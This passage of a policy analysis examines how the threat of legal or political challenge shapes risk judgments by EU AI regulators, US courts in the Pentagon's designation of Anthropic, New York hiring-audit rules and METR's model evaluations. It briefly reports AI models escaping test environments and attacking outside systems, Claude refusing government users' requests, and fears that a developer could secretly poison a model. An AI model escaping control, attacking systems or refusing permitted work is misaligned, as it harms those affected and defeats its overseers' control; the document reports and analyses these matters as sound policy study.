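| Request for reassessment | The developer of a designated model | The Commission withdraws the designation |
| Lawsuit in the General Court | The developer, and occasionally others | The court annuls the decision |
| Formal alert | The Act's scientific panel of independent experts | The Commission may designate the model |
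| Complaint about a breach of the rules | Companies that build products on the model | The AI Office may investigate |

If the Commission wrongly leaves a dangerous model out of the systemic-risk category, the developer has no reason to object, so someone else would have to. The scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert, but the Commission does not have to act on it. Companies that use the model in their own products can complain that its developer is breaking the rules, though they may not want to quarrel with a supplier. An ordinary citizen can complain to a national authority about an AI system, such as a program for screening job applicants, but has no specific right to demand that the Commission reclassify the underlying model.

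Outsiders would also find it hard to sue. To challenge a decision addressed to someone else, a person normally has to show that it affects them individually, in a way that distinguishes them from everyone else. The EU's Court of Justice set this test in 1963, in a case about a clementine importer, and still applies it. In 2021 it refused to hear a case from families in several countries who wanted stricter climate targets, because climate change affects everyone. By the same logic, a person threatened by a dangerous AI model will find it harder to sue the more people the model threatens.

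A competitor has a better chance of challenging the European Commission in court. In 2024 the browser company Opera sued the Commission for deciding not to place Microsoft's Edge browser under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant technology platforms. If anyone sues the Commission for clearing an AI model, it may well be a rival developer, whose interest in restricting the model would have little to do with safety.

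Outsiders may not know that there is a decision to contest. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk category, but the Act doesn't require it to explain why a particular model is missing. The model may have been trained with too little computation to qualify, or its developer may have persuaded the Commission that it was harmless.

### The predicted direction

Like the old one-way appeals against patent refusals, these rules give developers more ways to contest a restriction than they give anyone to contest a clearance. If nothing else influenced the Commission, we would expect it to accept developers' arguments too readily and designate too few models below the threshold.

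Two things should weaken this effect. Developers have to produce the evidence that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the model stays in the category if they fail. An official who is unsure can therefore reject their arguments without proving that the model is dangerous. Many developers also have little reason to fight the classification itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code in 2025 on how to meet these duties, although Meta refused. A fine, or an order to take a model off the market, would hurt developers much more than the classification. R, the adverse consequences the official can expect from restricting, is therefore probably low for classifying a leading company's model and much higher for punishing that company later.

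The EU courts also defer somewhat to the EU's institutions on scientific questions. In 2002 the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although a scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk. The court accepted that the institutions could act before they had proof, as long as the risk was more than hypothetical.

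This deference has limits. The Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when people inhale it as a powder. Manufacturers and suppliers sued, and in 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. It held that the EU's expert committee had left out relevant facts when it calculated how far the particles had overloaded the lungs of rats in the main study. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2025. A developer could similarly challenge the Commission's reading of a capability test, for example by arguing that the testers gave the model unrealistic help.

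The remaining pressure comes from people who would blame the Commission for doing too little, such as members of the European Parliament, journalists and the victims of an accident. This pressure will usually be weak before an accident and strong after one. As a result, the Commission is most likely to lean towards clearing models whose dangers nobody has seen yet, and it may lean towards restricting models whose dangers have just been in the news. This is an inference from the procedures and from other fields, because there are too few decisions under the Act to test it.

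### Private certifiers

A different part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical devices or to recognise faces. Most developers of systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, can certify their own systems. Developers of certain biometric systems, and of AI in products that already need outside certification, must hire a notified body, which is a private certifier approved by a national authority.

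The developer pays the notified body and can usually choose between several. If it dislikes a body's decision, it can take future business elsewhere, as a borrower can after a poor credit rating. The Act makes this somewhat harder. An applicant must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and a notified body must tell the others when it refuses or withdraws an approval.

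The Act also requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including decisions to issue certificates, but it doesn't specify who can appeal. The Commission's original proposal would have opened the procedure to anyone with a legitimate interest. If the eventual rules let only applicants appeal, notified bodies will face formal challenges for refusing certificates and almost none for granting them. Even outsiders with a right of appeal would have trouble using it, because the technical file is largely confidential.

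Lawsuits after an accident could create some pressure in the other direction. A French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, and a patient in Germany sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had approved the manufacturer's quality system. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections but must act when it has evidence of a problem. It left compensation to national law, so a certifier of AI systems may face serious liability in one country and hardly any in another.

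There is hardly any record of such certifications yet, and the rules are still changing. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments that mostly concern industrial AI and products already regulated under other laws, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026).

### Why regulators like to count operations

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

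6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24,

which is just below the threshold in the AI Act. Doubling the number of parameters gives 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. The developer can do this sum before training begins, and a judge can check it without deciding whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

The Commission has done well in court when it relied on numbers of this kind. In 2024 the General Court rejected a suit by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, against its designation under the Digital Markets Act. That law also sets numerical thresholds but lets a company show that it is an exception, and the court found ByteDance's evidence too weak. In 2025 the court rejected a suit by the online shop Zalando, which the Commission had placed under stricter rules for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only some of its roughly 83 million visitors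 should count. Numerical tests can therefore still lead to disputes over what to count, and AI developers may dispute whether to include the operations used to generate artificial training data.

The effect on an official's incentives can be estimated with the threshold formula. Let s be the chance that the developer sues over a restriction, a the chance that it then wins, D the cost to the official of defending the case and B the additional cost of losing it. The expected cost of challenges to a restriction is

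R = s(D + aB).

Suppose D = 10 and B = 40. If a model is above 10^25 operations, the presumption favours the Commission, so the developer might sue only 20 per cent of the time and win 5 per cent of those cases. R is then 0.2 × (10 + 0.05 × 40), or 2.4. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold based on capability tests, the developer might sue half the time and win 30 per cent of those cases, so R is 11. With L = 10, H = 90 and C = 2, as in the earlier example, the official would restrict the first model if its chance of being dangerous exceeds about 10 per cent, but the second only if its chance exceeds 19 per cent. If both models had a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, the official would restrict only the first, because that decision is easier to defend.

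This matters more because algorithms keep improving, so computation does not closely track danger. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. A threshold of 10^26, the figure in California's 2025 law on frontier models, would appear not to cover these models.

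Kaplan's figures suggest that the EU's threshold will become less useful. Because it is ten times lower, they don't show that any leading model is already below it. But suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model as capable as one trained today with 10^26 operations would then need fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. By then it would probably no longer be among the most advanced, so it might not meet the Act's definition of the category either. It would still be as dangerous as it is today, except to the extent that people had learned to defend against it.

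The count also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question, although many models do better on hard problems when given longer to work. It can flag an old model that needed a lot of computation but is now unremarkable. The second mistake is easier to correct because the developer has a strong incentive to point it out.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation used to train Anthropic's models have usually been too high. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its models, but it is the only party that knows the true figures. An outsider who suspects that a company should have notified the Commission can rarely prove it.

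As algorithms improve, more of the models that should worry the Commission will fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and it has the power to designate models below it partly for this reason. But using that power requires a capability judgment, which is harder to defend in court than applying the threshold, so the Commission has the strongest reason to hold back on these models.

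### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its first known cases concern two incidents from the same summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

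By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission itself says only that it has sent the requests and is assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

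The companies' best defence may again be unrelated to how dangerous their conduct was. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act covered the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment.

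The Commission could argue that the incidents fall outside the exemption, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an escape. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case would be much stronger if a model involved, or a closely related model, was already on sale in the EU.

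An official who remembers the ruling in Rome might prefer a narrower case, such as one about late or incomplete incident reports, where the exemption is less of a threat. If the Commission brings a narrow case, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it was being timid or reading the law correctly.

So far the Commission has acted fairly quickly. It sent the requests within about ten weeks of gaining its powers, to two companies that can afford any lawyer. But these incidents were unusual because they had identifiable victims and the developers had disclosed them, so the Commission would have faced obvious criticism for doing nothing. Its response is weak evidence of how it would treat a model that had performed alarmingly in tests but had not yet harmed anyone.

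### The threat of American tariffs

Companies can also rely on their government for support. On 21 July 2026, members of the US Congress urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into two EU technology laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The US Trade Representative responded that the fine "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The day after the fine, Trump announced a trade investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

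None of this concerned the AI Act, and the lawmakers' request did not stop the fine on Google. But the companies that the AI Office is most likely to investigate are also American, so its officials have to consider the possibility of a similar response. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* argues that foreign governments now have enough leverage to make enforcing the rules do Europe more harm than not enforcing them.

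A tariff differs from a lawsuit because European exporters and their workers bear most of the cost, while the official who made the decision may bear none. It still shifts the decision threshold. If every restriction brings an expected loss of T from tariffs, whether or not the restriction was justified, a regulator who cares only about the public will restrict when

p > (L + T) / (L + H).

With L = 10, H = 90 and T = 20, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.30. This regulator might be right to weigh a real loss to the public, and is not protecting themselves. But the government making the threat sets T, and can make it as large as it needs to be.

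National data protection authorities have some protection from this pressure because the GDPR requires them to be independent of their governments. The AI Office has less because it belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Its officials can't openly cite a tariff threat as the reason for leaving a model out of the systemic-risk category, because the AI Act bases that decision on the model's capabilities and reach. To give in, they would have to report that the model was less capable than they believed, or delay the decision by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

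## The Pentagon's risk designation of Anthropic

The pressures on European regulators mostly favour leniency, but officials in the United States have judged an AI company to be a danger even though they could expect it to sue. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers who might tamper with the government's computer systems. The department had never applied the term to an American company before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

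The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The government put its internal record on the California court's public docket, so outsiders can compare what officials wrote about the risk with what they were doing at the time.

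### From contract to designation

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system can pick a target and fire without a human decision. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

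That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing laws were written without anticipating the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and forbade military contractors to do any business with the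 company. The Pentagon's risk memo is dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### What the two laws require

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Much the same, plus extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
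| Milder measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The law itself requires none in advance | Before the decision, unless national security is urgent |
| Court | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |

Both laws call for a risk judgment, since officials only have to find that a supplier *may* tamper with a system. Neither law specifies how likely the tampering must be, so a court has to decide how much evidence makes a suspicion reasonable.

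### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under Section 3252 on 27 August. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she still looked for evidence behind each of the Pentagon's reasons.

The whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over the task in a reorganisation.

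Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael repeated his fear in a declaration of 17 March, but in his next one, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. Shavell's defence of appeals predicts this kind of correction, but the Pentagon kept the designation after abandoning the main reason for it.

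The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but argued that the company had become hostile and might secretly "poison" a future version. Michael had written that the risk grew from manageable to unacceptable during the negotiations, partly because of Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin held that the designation was retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. She also found no concrete reason to suspect sabotage, and held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

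She thought the officials' behaviour contradicted the memo. Hegseth had been ready to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so it is hard to explain the email by supposing that a deal would have removed the danger.

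The Pentagon did have a reason to want another supplier. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier who reserves such control creates uncertainty for the military even if it never intends sabotage. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The government answered that ending its purchases would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. But Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors.

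### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the exclusion of Claude under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from carrying out government users' requests. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as needed.

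This reasoning applies even if there is no secret switch and no wish to harm the United States. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas had asked the lawyers to set aside the heated rhetoric and the fear of a real-time shutdown, because the Pentagon would still be left with an unpredictable model. The wording of Section 4713 supports him, since "any person" can be the source of the risk. The worry is also reasonable, because a model trained to follow its developer's principles may refuse in ways that no test revealed, and in combat a refusal could get people killed.

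The incidents look like weaker evidence in Lin's account. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a remark to a contractor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Anthropic's competitors are also unpredictable, since their models refuse some requests too. If unpredictability is enough for a designation, the Pentagon could designate any of them.

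The majority rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice because the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then let it respond. The government's lawyer said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, although it had allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Lin, considering the other designation, found that no urgency excused the lack of warning.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she found that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not rule on the free speech question. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and pointed out that Congress wrote the law with hostile nations and other bad actors in mind, according to Courthouse News. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed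 to a narrower meaning.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the exclusion under Section 4713 stands. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling too.

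### One timeline, two explanations

The two courts applied different laws, so both could be right about what each law covers. But they disagree about why the Pentagon acted, even though both relied on the same dates.

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term must have caused the designation, because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's public advocacy until then. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused the term (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage). Lin reasoned that the publicity must have been the cause, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody at the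 Pentagon had called them a security risk until the argument became public.

Each judge rules out one cause because it had been present all along, but that is true of both causes. The new event in late February was Anthropic's public statement rejecting an ultimatum. Because the refusal and the publicity came together, the timing can't show which one the Pentagon was reacting to. A company that had refused the same term quietly would be a useful comparison, but there may not be one, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised these concerns.

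The scope of the measures is better evidence of motive. Hegseth banned contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, and the government conceded that no law authorised the ban. In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower designation, under which contractors could still use Claude for other customers (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). The wider ban is hard to explain as a way to protect military systems, so punishment is the more likely motive. The motive for excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems is less clear, because an official with no grudge might also have wanted that.

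### Why the threat of a lawsuit did not deter it

If Lin is right, political conflict led officials to overstate a risk. The threshold formula suggests why a likely lawsuit would not have stopped them. In the earlier example, with L = 10, H = 90, R = 12 and C = 2, the threshold was 0.20. But by 2 March the President and Hegseth had both announced the outcome, and Hegseth had called his decision final. An official who then reported that Anthropic posed no special risk could expect serious trouble. If that raises C to 25, the threshold falls to (10 + 12 − 25)/100, or −0.03, and the official would restrict the company regardless of the evidence. R may also have been lower than 12, since government lawyers handle the defence and courts often defer to the government on national security.

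This would distort the report more than the threshold. The law requires a finding of risk, so an official who wanted the designation for another reason had to write that the risk existed. Michael may also have believed what he wrote. He knew what his superiors thought before he began, like the people in Tetlock's experiment who knew their listener's views.

The formula fits Hegseth himself less well. In Lin's account, he was retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism, which is a challenge in the sense used here, rather than giving way to it. In Prendergast's and Leaver's models, officials try to keep a potential critic quiet by giving it what it wants. An official with enough power can instead try to silence the critic by punishing it, and the critic's complaints then make a harsh judgment more likely.

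If Katsas is right, the judgment was defensible and there is no skew to explain. Even if Lin's findings are correct, one error in an unusually bitter dispute isn't enough to show whether the Pentagon tends to overstate the risks of companies that criticise it.

### What a win in court reveals

The appeals court's decision does not settle whether the Pentagon's judgment was sound. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the majority found real support in the record but also treated weighing the risks of new technology as the Secretary's responsibility. Such deference, which the Supreme Court has also required in environmental cases, protects unsound judgments as well as sound ones.

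Suppose officials make 100 designations, of which 70 are sound. A very deferential court upholds 69 of the sound ones and 27 of the unsound ones, so about 72 per cent of the surviving designations are sound, barely more than the original 70 per cent. A more searching court upholds 56 of the sound ones and 6 of the unsound ones, so 90 per cent of the survivors are sound, but it also strikes down 14 designations that the country needed. Nearly 150 former judges urged the appeals court not to defer merely because the government invokes national security (Foretek (2026), in *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*). The argument for deference is that losing any one of those 14 designations could do serious harm to national security.

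The case may also affect risk judgments outside government. Amodei made such a judgment about his own product when he told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Other developers now have a reason to tell the Pentagon that their models are ready, or to say nothing. In a brief supporting Anthropic in the California court, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Nobody has measured whether developers have become quieter about risks.

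## Private auditors and evaluators of AI systems

A regulator can usually order a company to hand over documents, but a private auditor of an AI system sees only what the company agrees to show. A developer that dislikes an audit therefore has much easier remedies than Anthropic had against the Pentagon.

Some companies sue researchers who study them. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 because he concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. A developer rarely needs to sue an auditor who works with its permission, because it can hold the auditor to a confidentiality agreement, remove passages from the report, refuse access to the next model or give the next job to someone else. Outsiders can also put pressure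 on auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

Auditors of AI systems face less pressure to be strict than financial auditors do. Investors sue financial auditors who miss a failing company, but a person harmed by an AI system may not know that anyone audited it. In the threshold formula, R is probably high and C low, which should make auditors of AI systems too lenient.

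The public record can look reassuring even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a hiring tool puts women at a disadvantage. The auditor might report that it doesn't, the employer might not publish an accurate audit, or the employer might decide that it needs no audit. Job applicants see no bad result in any of these cases, but the auditor's judgment is skewed only in the first.

### Bias audits in New York City

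New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains, the auditor must calculate an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 60 of 400 women (15 per cent) and 100 of 500 men (20 per cent), the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low ratio except publish it.

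An auditor can't do much to distort this calculation, but can choose what to measure. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, and they largely let the auditor choose and interpret the evidence. An auditor who wants repeat business could choose the scope and evidence that make the client look best. Nobody seems to have studied how often auditors do this.

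Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule a human's conclusion. A lawyer can advise an employer that its tool is not covered because recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. Only the employer knows whether recruiters use the score that way.

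For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may have used no automated tool and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without these documents is breaking the law.

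Almost all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have fixed or dropped the bad ones, as the law's supporters would hope. But selective publication could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 employers get audits, and 60 have ratios above 0.8. If half of those 60 publish, but only 2 of the other 40 do, the public sees 32 audits, of which 30 (94 per cent) have ratios above 0.8. The true share is 60 per cent, even though no auditor has misreported anything.

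Some evidence suggests that employers hold back audit results. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other people with experience of the law. Auditors described difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some clients reportedly paid for an audit and then, on legal advice, didn't publish it. These are second-hand accounts from a small group, so they don't show how common the practice is.

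The advice makes sense for the employer if enforcement is weak. Suppose publishing a ratio of 0.75 adds a 5 per cent chance of a discrimination suit that would cost $1 million, an expected cost of $50,000. Fines start at $500, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes, and can reach $1,500 for each further day of violation, or almost $550,000 for a year. If the chance of paying a full year's fines is 1 per cent, not publishing has an expected cost of about $5,500. The city would need to raise that chance to roughly 9 per cent for publishing to be cheaper.

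Enforcement seems to have been weak. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often didn't know a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. But an employer who published a poor ratio gave applicants evidence to use in court.

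The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should lead to more published audits. If the average ratio then falls, that would suggest employers had been hiding poor results, though the newly covered tools might also be worse.

### Evaluators who need the developer's cooperation

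Evaluators of the most advanced general-purpose models test for dangers such as a model escaping human control. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, takes no payment for this work, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Developers could withdraw that access. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, it did 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

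METR has been unusually open about how its dependence on AI companies affects its work. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own information or withdraw without anyone outside knowing. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the terms and made it slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

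This is probably the clearest public account of an anticipatory effect in AI evaluation. METR doesn't describe any threat, and wanting to keep the companies' cooperation was enough to produce the effect. It mostly changed the published evidence, and there is no sign that METR lowered its risk estimate. Leaving out a poorly supported claim is also good practice, unless METR held flattering claims to a looser standard, which outsiders can't check.

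METR has criticised Anthropic despite depending on the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the argument relied on a staff survey with too few responses, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

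### Redactions

Anthropic has had different rights over different METR reports. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR then approved the final text. Anthropic could veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

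| METR's work in 2026 | Developer's rights | Effect on the published text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot with four companies | Silent withdrawal, redaction of its own information | Some supporting details removed without a note |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Veto, redaction | No redactions, minor changes |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

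Anthropic redacted nothing from the review it could have vetoed, but it redacted a great deal from the later assessment. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the assessment used closely guarded data such as benchmark scores for unreleased models. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of the pressure on an evaluator.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If the redacted evidence supported 3 and a cautious evaluator reported 2, readers could not tell. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially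 sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence might increase the risk.

METR's access also let it correct the impression Anthropic had given. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement was accurate, but METR, which calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early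 warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with about the same access as its risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, without publishing information that competitors or malicious users could exploit. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in each category. METR's November assessment allowed the redaction of any non-public information, so it may not be a fair test of these narrower terms.

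Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff for the job. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Such ties could make an evaluator lenient even if it didn't fear a challenge, so the cause of a skew would be harder to identify. However, Anthropic has publicised METR's access so widely that ending it after a critical report would be embarrassing, which may give METR more bargaining power than it had as an occasional reviewer.

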